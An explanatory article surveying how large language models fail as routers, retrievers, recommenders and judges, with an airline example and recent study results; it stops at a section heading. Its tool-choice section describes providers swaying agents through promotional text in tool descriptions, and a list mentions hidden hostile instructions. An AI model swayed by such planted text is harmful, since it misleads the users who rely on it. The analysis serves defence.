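# Failure modes of large language models used as routers, retrievers, recommenders and evaluators

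## What do language models do as routers, retrievers, recommenders and evaluators?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Most people know these models as chatbots, but developers also build them into other software to make decisions. A *router* chooses a handler for a request, such as another model, a software tool, a department or a fixed procedure. A *retriever* selects a set of texts that bear on a request. A *recommender* takes a request and a list of candidates, such as products, and chooses one or ranks them. An *evaluator*, or judge, chooses between two outputs or scores a single one, for example to decide whether a draft answer is good enough to send.

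In a hypothetical example, an airline's customer assistant performs all four roles. A passenger writes that the airline has cancelled her Friday flight to Lisbon and asks for a refund or, failing that, another flight. The assistant routes her message to the refunds procedure rather than those for baggage, seating or complaints. It then retrieves the fare rules for her ticket, recommends one of six later flights for rebooking, drafts a reply and evaluates the draft for accuracy before sending it. Drafting is ordinary text generation, but the other four steps are decisions, and the reply can still read smoothly when one of them is wrong.

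A model's *context* is all the text it receives when it produces an answer, including the developer's instructions, the passenger's message, earlier messages and any documents the system has fetched. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training.

### Routing and escalation

The airline's router sorts messages by *intent*, the category of need behind each one, and the application supports a limited number of categories. A request for visa help is out of scope because it fits none of them, and the router should decline it or hand it to a person. *Towards Generalized Routing* (2025) describes three ways to build such a router. Hand-written rules match keywords and handle unexpected wording poorly. Trained classifiers are more flexible but need many good examples of requests labeled with the correct destination. Language models are now the dominant approach, though they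 still choose unreliably when the list of possible handlers is long.

Other routers choose between models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines model routing as a single decision that sends a query to one model in a pool, so that cheap models can take the easy questions. In a *cascade*, a small model answers first, and the system escalates to a stronger, more expensive model only if the first answer's estimated quality is too low. A router chooses before any answer exists, using the query and perhaps some facts about each model, such as its price or specialism. A cascade can also use the first answer, along with confidence scores or the verdict of a separate checker. It therefore contains an evaluator, and its decisions about when to escalate can be no better than that evaluator's judgments.

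### Retrieval, embeddings and reranking

A model's training data ends at some date and does not include private documents such as an airline's internal fare rules. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies missing information by fetching documents when a question is asked and placing them in the model's context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the method, combining the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an external, searchable memory. The combined system generated more specific and factual text than a strong model without the memory.

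The fetching itself can work by shared words. BM25, a standard formula, scores a document by how often the words of the query occur in it and gives rare words more weight. The alternative is to use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in space, and texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The system computes the arrows for its documents in advance. When a question comes in, the system computes one more arrow and ranks the documents by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between question *q* and document *d*:

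sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If each text had two numbers instead of a thousand, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Comparing the question with every stored arrow takes too long in a large collection. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that practical systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is slightly less accurate but much faster.

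*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the geometry to work by Salton and colleagues in 1975 and identifies its underlying assumption that similarity indicates relevance. That is often good enough, but a rule on refunds when the passenger cancels and a rule on refunds when the airline cancels share nearly all their vocabulary and most of their subject, and only one applies to the Lisbon flight.

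Part of the difficulty is that an embedding model processes the question and the document separately, as *Lychee-Reranker* (2026) points out, so the system compares only their vectors. A *reranker* processes them together and can detect whether the passage answers the question. This is slower, so systems do a fast search first. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the search returns tens or hundreds of candidates, the reranker sorts them, and only the top few reach the model that writes the answer. A reranker can score one passage at a time (*pointwise*), compare two (*pairwise*), or order many at once (*listwise*).

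Reranking can only reorder what the first search returned. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (Wan, Jünger and colleagues, 2026) stresses that even the strongest generator cannot recover what the retriever failed to find. Its system replaces the first search with a model that works down from topics to documents to passages, keeping the most promising branches at each level. This system can still miss a relevant passage if it drops the branch containing it, because it never returns to a dropped branch for that question.

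### Recommending and judging

Much like a reranker, a recommender takes a request and a list of options and puts the options in order. But a reranker's top passages go to another model as evidence, whereas a recommendation goes to someone who may act on it, so the airline or hotel ranked first can gain a customer. There may also be no single right answer. For example, the best flight to Lisbon depends on whether the passenger would rather arrive early or avoid changing planes.

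*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways that language models recommend. A model can score each item separately, for instance by predicting a click or a rating. It can also rank a whole group of candidates together, which is the most direct method but often does worse than simpler ones unless the group is very small. Or it can write its suggestions freely, without a fixed list, which means it can propose a flight that does not exist. *AgenticRec* (2026) is part of newer work on recommender agents, which call software tools before making a recommendation.

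Like rerankers, evaluators can be pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one response by itself. In a typical prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge is told to rate a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return a single whole number with no explanation. In pairwise judging, the judge receives two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as f(i, r_m, r_n) → s, where *i* is the instruction, *r_m* and *r_n* are the responses, and *s* is the selection, either *m* or *n*.

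Language models judge replies more accurately when they compare two than when they score each one separately, at least under controlled conditions. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) used 403 pairs of assistant replies. In each pair, one reply used the customer's history properly and the other contained a single deliberate error, such as following a preference the customer had since changed. When model judges scored the replies one at a time, they gave the good reply a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. When they compared the replies side by side, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time.

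Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a weakness in pairwise comparison. When they added features that judges like but that have no bearing on quality, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. This conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' result than it first appears to, because comparing two answers emphasizes any difference between them, relevant or not. Liu and colleagues matched each pair on completeness, factual correctness and style, so little but the error distinguished the replies. Tripathi and colleagues added the kind of irrelevant difference that such matching removes.

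The airline's self-check is a pointwise judgement of one draft, with nothing to compare it to, so the 89% figure can't be used to predict how well the check will perform.

### Why the same model fails differently in each role

One model can fill all four roles, and only the question has to change. Vendors have sold *decision models* for this purpose since September 2026, when the company TypeSafe AI announced a model named Jev. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines them by their interface, in which the caller supplies a text and a closed list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option and no free text. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) lists three types of question: yes/no, a choice from a list, and a score on a rubric. The airline could use a choice to route the message, a yes/no question to test each fare rule for relevance, another choice to pick the flight,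 and a score to grade the reply.

Restricting a model to a closed list of answers ensures that its output is usable, but not that it is correct. In *Decision Models*, Zhang and Qi (2026) tested eleven configurations of decision models and general language models on 1,000 cases. With its reasoning step switched off, the open model Qwen3.8 returned a valid output every time but was wrong in 218 cases. Its accuracy was 92.5% on classification and routing, 81.2% on questions about evidence in documents, and 70.0% on judging whether a product matches a search. With reasoning switched on, these figures rose to 96.9%, 96.9% and 92.0%.

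These numbers do not isolate the effect of the role. The product cases require a fine distinction between an exact match, a substitute, a complement and an irrelevant item, which may be harder than sorting a banking query. Either way, a good routing score is weak evidence that the model will recommend well.

Even within one job, a model's performance can depend on the form of the question. Gruber tested Drex Max v1.1, which led a public leaderboard of decision models on 13 November 2026. It came last as a reranker among the 14 leaderboard models tested when a single multiple-choice question covered all the candidate passages, but third when each passage had its own yes/no question.

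The roles differ in what the model receives, what it may return, and who can notice a mistake. The airline's assistant shows all three differences.

| Role | Input | Permitted output | A possible error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The passenger's message | One procedure from a fixed list | The baggage procedure | A reply about suitcases |
| Retriever | The message and the airline's whole document store | Any few passages from the store | Last year's fare rules | Someone checking the date of the source |
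| Recommender | The message, the fare rules and six flights | One flight, or an order | A flight with a needless overnight stop | Very little, if the passenger sees only one offer |
| Evaluator | The draft reply, perhaps with the fare rules | A score | A high score for a reply that promises the wrong sum | A person rechecking replies that passed, or a later dispute |

The router's mistake is the easiest to catch, because the passenger knows what she asked for. A retriever's mistake is harder for her to catch, because she doesn't know the fare rules, which is why she wrote in. An evaluator's mistake removes a chance to catch a mistake made elsewhere in the system.

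The roles also differ in how easily a developer can measure errors. For a router, staff can label a thousand old messages with the correct procedure and count the router's errors against this *ground truth*, answers known to be right independently of the model. For retrieval, someone has to identify which passages in a large store answer each question. For a recommendation, the ground truth may not exist, since two sensible passengers with the same ticket might choose different flights.

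### How researchers have classified such failures

The broadest list comes from Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a paper from Microsoft Security Research that names fifteen failure modes at the level of the whole application and puts them in three groups:

- **Reasoning:** false statements, self-contradiction, plans that stall or loop, overconfidence, and failure to follow the constraints of the task.
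- **Input and context:** ambiguous prompts, hostile instructions hidden in the input, loss of earlier context, unfamiliar subject matter, and conflicting instructions.
- **System and operation:** wrong calls to tools, breakdowns in the tools themselves, lost communication between models, breaches of business rules, and quality lost to cost-cutting.

Drawing on earlier literature, Vinay argues that these breakdowns are failures of systems rather than models, and that fluent text hides them. Vinay did not measure how often each mode occurs, so developers can use the list to identify possible failures but not to decide which to check first. The list also isn't organised by the four roles. For example, a refund request sent to the baggage desk might count as an ambiguous prompt, a wrong tool call or a breach of business rules, depending on the cause. None of the fifteen modes covers a retriever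 missing a document or a recommender favouring whichever item is listed first, and Vinay mentions unreliable judges only when discussing how people test these systems.

Other schemes start from reports of what went wrong. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source models, and traces most of them to configuration and deployment and fewer to flaws in the models themselves. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. It sorts the complaints by the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI published by NIST, the US standards institute, and "valid and reliable" drew the most. Both studies depend on people noticing a problem and writing about it, so they miss failures that users don't notice, such as a better flight that a model never showed them.

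Engineers more often sort failures by the part of the software that broke. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of a standard for connecting models to tools, reviews separate taxonomies for prompts, tool use, agents and the engines that run the models. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) comes closest to a division by role, though only within retrieval-augmented generation. It has six categories, including retrieval failure, filtering error and generation failure. It assigns each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so a bad answer counts as a retrieval failure if the search found nothing useful.

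The four roles overlap, which makes it harder to sort failures by role, and no standard taxonomy does so. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) lists routing and an evaluation loop among the characteristics of agentic RAG, in which the system plans its own searches, so a single "retriever" may also act as a router and an evaluator. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) treats ranking documents and judging their relevance as the same problem, since both require predicting how relevant a document is to a query. One model often does both jobs in the same product, and an error in its ranking can then carry over into its relevance judgments.

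## Why does a router misread a request or choose the wrong tool?

To build a router that sorts messages by intent, a developer first writes a fixed list of intents, such as refund, rebooking, baggage and complaint. A classifier, either a small trained model or a large language model with the list in its prompt, then matches each message to one intent and returns that label with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system follows the route for that intent. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as asking the customer to clarify or handing the message to a person.

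The best threshold for routing a request automatically depends on the penalty for each outcome. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with 47,837 IT support tickets in eight categories. It assigned a penalty of 0 to a correct route, 1 to a check by a person and 5 to a wrong route. If the router is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for routing a ticket automatically is 5(1 − *p*), which is lower than the penalty for a person's check whenever *p* is above 0.8.

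A classifier's score is not a true probability, so Gupta compared five thresholds on a separate set of tickets and kept 0.60, which had the lowest cost. The classifier, a simple statistical model that weighs the words in a ticket, gave scores that were too low. It was right on about 85% of the tickets it scored between 0.6 and 0.7. On new tickets, the threshold cut wrong routes from 15.3% to 3.5% and the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472. In exchange, people had to handle 29.5% of the tickets, and the calculation assumes that they always choose correctly.

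A confidence threshold helps only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples per category, reported a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket but was right on only 45.9% of them, so no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Gupta adjusted the confidence scores of four language models, each with two prompts, to match their actual accuracy and then applied the 0.8 threshold. Seven of the eight setups sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth routed 19 of 1,000. The test put the language models at a disadvantage. They were all small by 2026 standards and saw only the category names and at most 24 examples, without definitions, while the trained classifiers had learned from 33,486 labeled tickets.

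### Requests outside the list

A classifier whose only labels are the supported intents divides all its confidence among them, so it labels a question about visas as refund, baggage or another supported intent. A developer can add an "out of scope" label, but the classifier then has to recognise kinds of request that nobody anticipated.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared two ways of detecting out-of-scope requests, which match none of the available labels. They used CLINC150, a public dataset with 150 intents in ten domains. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on labeled examples that included some out-of-scope requests, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the list of labels. Of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests in the test set, Claude caught 85.6% and RoBERTa 58.1%, so Claude sent 144 to a procedure that could not help and RoBERTa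 sent 419.

| Result on CLINC150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests caught, of 1,000 | 856 | 581 |
| Supported requests routed correctly, of 4,500 | about 4,014 | about 4,320 |
| Supported requests wrongly turned away | about 158 | about 11 |
| Correct overall | 88.5% | 89.1% |

Claude detected out-of-scope requests better than RoBERTa but wrongly turned away many more supported ones. The counts of requests wrongly turned away are calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of cases a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right. The two models' overall scores are statistically tied only because 18% of the test requests were out of scope. At the same error rates, Claude makes fewer mistakes than RoBERTa once out-of-scope requests exceed about 20% of traffic. If an airline received 50 out-of-scope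 requests in every 1,000 messages, RoBERTa would make about 59 mistakes and Claude about 110. Claude would then be the better choice only if mishandling an out-of-scope request did about five times as much harm as a mistake on a supported one.

It is also unclear whether large language models are better than smaller models at detecting out-of-scope requests. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) tested both on transcripts of television dialogue with 30 intents. On out-of-scope lines, the best large model, Mixtral 8×7B, had an F1 of 0.39, against 0.49 for BERT, an older, smaller model trained on ten examples per intent. But BERT got only 10.5% of the in-scope lines right, apparently because it rejected most of them, and a classifier that rejects nearly everything will catch most out-of-scope requests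 without being able to tell them from in-scope ones.

Vague categories cause a related error. In seven of the eight language-model setups that Gupta tested, the most common mistake was sending tickets to "Miscellaneous" when they belonged in a specific category.

### Two intents in one message

An airline passenger who wants a refund or, failing that, another flight has two intents, and a router that returns only one label misses one of them. Adding labels for combinations of intents is an awkward solution. ATIS, a dataset of air-travel queries, has compound labels such as "flight + airfare", and Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude often returned plausible combinations that were not on the list. This partly explains why Claude scored 84.1% on ATIS while RoBERTa scored 95.9%.

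The alternative is to let the model name several intents. *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (Ahmad, Kowol and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models by giving them 20 examples and asking for every intent in a turn of dialogue. The best of them, Mistral-7B, reached an average F1 of only 0.50, and a trained BERT classifier did better. The three open models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

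Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, examined whether a classifier can flag a mixed message. Their classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. A training-free method, VecStat, records the mean and variance of these numbers for example prompts in each category, then assigns a new prompt to the category with the most similar statistics. The training-based methods train a small neural network on the same examples.

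For the mixed-intent test, Chen and colleagues interleaved mathematics and programming text at five known ratios, once with each subject first. A good classifier should give a prompt that is 30% mathematics a 30% probability of being mathematics. With the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, VecStat's typical error was 0.12 when code came first and 0.09 when mathematics did. The trained networks' errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.27. The least accurate network overall used only the activations at the end of the prompt, which made it sensitive to which subject came last. Better probabilities help only if the system acts on them, for instance by asking the user which request to handle first, because a router that takes only the top label still ignores the other request.

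The training-free methods were also more accurate when wording pointed to the wrong category. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o disguise mathematics problems as programming tasks. With Qwen3-32B and the lightest disguise, the two trained networks recognised 12% and 62% of the problems as mathematics, while the training-free methods recognised 65% to 92%. All of these lightweight classifiers failed almost completely on the heaviest disguise, while GPT-5, when asked directly, recognised 64% of the problems.

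### Overlapping labels

Trained networks are more accurate than VecStat when categories are similar. Chen and colleagues tested both with Qwen3-8B on problems from seven branches of mathematics. The better of two trained networks averaged 79%, and the better version of VecStat averaged 55%. On prealgebra, the network got 53% of the problems right and VecStat got 2%.

A router can misread a request because the boundary between two categories may be a convention of the application, which general knowledge of language doesn't always settle. For example, "remind me about my schedule for the afternoon" can reasonably be read as a question about the calendar or as a request to set a reminder. One model in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) classified it as a calendar question, but the dataset's label was for setting a reminder.

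Developers can write down the conventions that distinguish similar labels. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) describes a method used at Amazon that finds the pairs of labels a model confuses and generates a rule for telling each pair apart. The hardest test had 351 product categories. An embedding search shortlisted ten labels, which included the correct one in 86% of cases. Adding labels that the model had previously confused with those on the shortlist raised this to 98.1%. But it also gave the model more similar labels to choose between, and the share of cases in which the correct label was available but the model chose wrongly rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. The rules reduced that share to 17.1%. Overall F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.655 when the prompt listed every label.

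The rules need labeled examples and someone to check them. The three researchers accepted 87.3% of a sample of 50. Fine-tuned classifiers still did better than the rule-based method when trained on the full data, scoring 0.800 and 0.817. With a tenth of that data, their scores fell to 0.232 and 0.318, while the rule-based method still scored 0.702.

Some intents overlap too much for any classifier to separate. On the television dialogue that Castillo-López and colleagues used, people agreed with the official labels only about 60% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the intents overlap. In that case, merging or redefining the labels makes more sense than replacing the model.

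### Missing conversation history

Suppose the passenger's next message is "Make it Saturday instead." On its own, this could refer to a flight, a hotel or a callback. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes such fragments to people's habit of minimizing effort, which leads them to use pronouns and vague instructions once a conversation is under way. *Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Multi-Turn Intent Classification* (2024) defines the task as finding the intent of the last message given the earlier ones. Castillo-López and colleagues supplied the three preceding utterances as context.

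A model given the conversation history may still use it poorly. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns instead of stating it at once lowered average accuracy by 36.3 percentage points across eight models. A further clarification that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points. When the user considered a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the same conversation without the proposal. These tests measured whether models completed tasks, which is harder than choosing a label, so the loss in routing may be smaller. But the results suggest that the airline's router could still send a passenger to the voucher procedure after they ask about a travel voucher and turn it down.

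### When the list changes

A trained classifier can return only the labels it had during training. Rodrigues and Vas showed this by splitting CLINC150's intents into two imaginary applications with 75 intents each. RoBERTa, trained on the first application, scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because none of the second application's labels was among its possible outputs. Claude, which received the relevant list of intents in its prompt, scored 94.3% and 93.9%. In a live service, the change would usually be smaller and harder to notice. If an airline added a procedure for travel vouchers, an old classifier would keep sending voucher requests to refunds or complaints, while its accuracy on everything else stayed the same.

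Adding a category to a language model's list takes an edit to the prompt, whereas VecStat needs statistics from examples of the new category and a trained network needs retraining. But Claude's median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa, and Claude cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests.

Hybrid systems try to limit that expense by calling a language model only when a cheap classifier's label is uncertain. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, which they built around a classifier that their company, Telepathy Labs, runs in a live service. The classifier labels every message, and a second component scores how poorly the message resembles the training examples. The score is used to gauge doubt about the label, not how hard the request will be to answer. If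 it is too high, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters receives descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope".

On the company's own user requests, this system had an F1 of 0.857 with a moderate threshold and 0.850 when every message went to Llama, so the extra calls did not improve F1. Fine-tuning mattered more, since sending every message to Llama without fine-tuning gave an F1 of 0.748.

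The design cannot correct the classifier's confident mistakes. On requests to a fitness-supplement retailer, Zaera and colleagues' system escalated between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope requests, depending on the threshold, but only 40% to 88% of supported requests that the classifier had mislabeled. Shortening the list of intents can also remove the right one. Castillo-López and colleagues passed on only the most likely intents, enough to account for 85% of the classifier's total probability. This helped cut the average response time with Llama-3 70B from 4.0 seconds to 2.2, but the right intent was missing from the list in just under 10% of cases.

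### Preferences among equivalent tools

Several software tools may do the same job, which complicates routing. Typically, a search produces a shortlist, the system places each tool's name, description and parameters in the context, and the model picks one. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how evenly models choose when any tool would do. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from a public marketplace, for tasks such as translation and weather forecasting, and wrote 100 queries for each group. They ran each query five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

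They measured bias as the distance between a model's choices and an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here *K* is the number of tools and *Pᵢ* is the share of choices that went to tool *i*. With five tools, an even split gives 0 and always choosing the same tool gives 0.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.370, so 37% of its choices would have had to go to other tools for an even split. The same formula, applied to positions in the list, measures position bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the weakest preference for particular tools, at 0.249, and the strongest for particular positions, at 0.504. The average of the two measures ranged from 0.249 to 0.377 across the seven models.

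Blankenstein and colleagues found that the similarity between a tool's description and the query best predicted how often the tool was chosen, but all the features they measured together explained less than 40% of the variation. Exposure in training also contributes. When they trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text full of one tool's details, that tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

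One proposed remedy has a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that can do the job, then picks one from that list at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. The method requires an extra model call per request, and Qwen3-14B left out about 11% of the suitable tools, though it almost never included an unsuitable one. Picking at random makes sense only if the listed tools are equivalent, because a faster or more reliable tool would get no more requests than the others.

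### Advertising in tool descriptions

Providers usually write their own tool descriptions, which gives them a reason to add sales language. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of such language by requiring GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini to call one of two tools whose listings differed in one respect. Adding four kinds of praise with no factual content, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On three kinds of task that Wang held back until the analysis was finalized, the gains were 35 and 31 points. Adding a checkable specification raised a tool's share about as much as adding a single superlative.

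Blankenstein and colleagues found little relationship between promotional words and a tool's popularity, which seems to conflict with Wang's result. But they compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways at once, and those differences could easily hide the effect of a few adjectives. Wang's experiment is the better test of the effect of praise, though it covers two small models and only two tools at a time.

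Order had an even larger effect. When the listings were identical, the tool listed first had a 72-point advantage in both models. In an earlier exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the tool listed second, so a provider can't assume the same position will help with every model.

Praise for a tool was most harmful when it led a model to choose one that could not do the job. This never happened when the tool lacked the required region or language, but when a numerical limit was too small, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Given a 300 MB file and a choice between tools with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Sales copy can also influence product recommendations, but a badly chosen tool may leave the task undone.

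Wang compared several remedies:

- **Structured fields.** Replacing prose with fields for each capability and limit, and removing the sales text, raised nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. For mini, the fields alone made no clear difference, and removing the sales text added 13 points.
- **A "Sponsored" label.** In exploratory tests this reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models and barely affected DeepSeek-V3. The promoted tool still came out ahead with most models.
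- **A warning in the model's instructions.** This changed the choices of one model in five, Claude, by 12 points.

Wang favours changing the registries, the directories where models find tools, because the effect of a warning or label varies so much between models. Providers are unlikely to stop praising their own tools voluntarily. In Wang's two-tool calculation, each provider gains by adding praise whatever its rival does, but if both add it, their shares are equal again and both have paid for the extra text. Registries could remove that incentive by hiding sales text from models and randomising the order of listings. They would also have to check the structured fields, where a provider could enter a false file-size limit. Wang did not test how well such checks would work.

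## Do routers send hard questions to stronger models?

Once the airline's assistant has identified what a passenger wants, another router may choose which model writes the answer. A small, cheap model can answer a question about how many bags she may check in, so the airline wants to pay for a stronger one only when the question needs it. Tests of commercial routers in 2026 found at most a weak tendency to send harder questions to stronger models.

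Developers have combined models to save money since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *FrugalGPT*, a cascade that passes a question to a stronger model when a scoring model rates the cheap model's answer as unreliable. *RouteLLM* (2024) is a router that chooses between one strong model and one weak one. Moslem and Kelleher say it predicts the probability that the strong model's answer would win a comparison. Its developers trained it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and on verdicts from a language-model judge, whose errors the router can learn. The consultancy IntuitionLabs quotes the developers as reporting 95% of GPT-4's performance with 26% of questions going to GPT-4, and later with only 14%.

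Newer routers may have dozens of models to choose from. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, give the rule that many of them follow. For question *j*, the router picks the model *i* with the highest value of

q̂ᵢⱼ − λ ĉᵢⱼ

Here *q̂ᵢⱼ* is the predicted probability that the model answers correctly, *ĉᵢⱼ* is the predicted cost of its answer, and *λ* is the minimum gain in accuracy required for each extra unit of cost. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of being right for 0.1 cents, and a strong model has a 90% chance for 2 cents. The strong model adds 20 percentage points for 1.9 cents, or about 10.5 points per extra cent. The router therefore picks the strong model if *λ* is 5 points per extra cent, and the cheap one if *λ* is 20. When the predictions are accurate, no other rule gets more correct answers, on average, for the same average cost.

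### Commercial routers against a random choice

Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in August 2026, most at more than one setting. They used 800 questions, 100 from each of eight categories: coding, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, question answering, office work, tool use, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The researchers recorded which model each router chose, then generated and graded that model's answer themselves. They also ran 26 models on every question and defined a question's difficulty as the share of those models that got it wrong.

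The baseline for a router is choosing between models at random, without looking at the question. If one model gets 80% right for $10 per 1,000 questions and another gets 90% right for $100, a coin toss between them gives 85% for $55 on average. On a plot of accuracy against cost, changing the odds can reach any other point on the straight line between the two models. A router has to score above that line to justify examining the question.

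The two models were Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort. None of the 14 router settings beat a random mix of the two at the same cost.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct | Points above or below the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter Auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 |
| OpenRouter Auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 |
| OpenRouter Auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 |
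| OpenRouter Auto Beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 |
| OpenRouter Auto Beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 |
| OpenRouter Auto Beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 |
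| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 |

Only vLLM's result was within the margin of error, and Wang and colleagues had fitted that router with their own training data from the same benchmarks. A random mix costing $10 per 1,000 questions got 81.2% right, more than any of the routers did at any price.

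The comparison is slightly unfair because some routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out only on 13 August. The researchers therefore compared those routers with a random mix of two older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the 14 settings then matched the random choice to within the margin of error, and the other nine still did worse. OpenRouter did poorly because it picks whichever models its users have called most often for similar tasks in the past week and doesn't try to predict which would answer best.

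The test used single English questions from public benchmarks, with one answer from each model. Real traffic may contain more easy questions, which would change the scores.

### Why the hardest questions gain little

Wang and colleagues use the term *difficulty blindness* for a weak or absent link between a question's difficulty and the strength of the model that receives it. They measured the link with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, using pairs of questions that differed in difficulty and went to models of different ability. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the harder question went to the stronger model, minus the share in which it went to the weaker one. It was highest for Azure's quality setting, at 0.18, which means the harder question went to the stronger model in about 59% of pairs. For OpenRouter Auto's high setting and Not Diamond's quality setting, the harder question more often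 went to the weaker model.

The usual rule gives a router little reason to do better. A standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows why. It predicts the probability that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *d*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one has an ability of 0.

| Difficulty | Strong model correct | Weak model correct | Gain from escalating |
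|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The gain is largest at a difficulty of 1, halfway between the two abilities, and shrinks towards zero as questions get easier or harder. If the gain must be at least 20 points to justify the strong model's extra cost, the router sends the question in the middle row to the strong model and leaves both the easiest and the hardest with the weak one.

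The same pattern appears with real models. Wang and colleagues divided questions into fifths by difficulty and escalated one fifth at a time from the small open model gpt-oss-20b to Opus 5. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth than when they escalated the hardest.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the operator wants. If both models will probably fail, paying for the stronger one yields few correct answers. Wang and colleagues believe that users would still want the stronger model to try, but they present this as a judgement that readers may reject. For an airline, handing the question to a person may be better than using either model, but the usual rule leaves out that option. The rule can explain why routers don't send the hardest questions to the stronger model, but not why they do worse than a coin toss.

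### Answer length and subject

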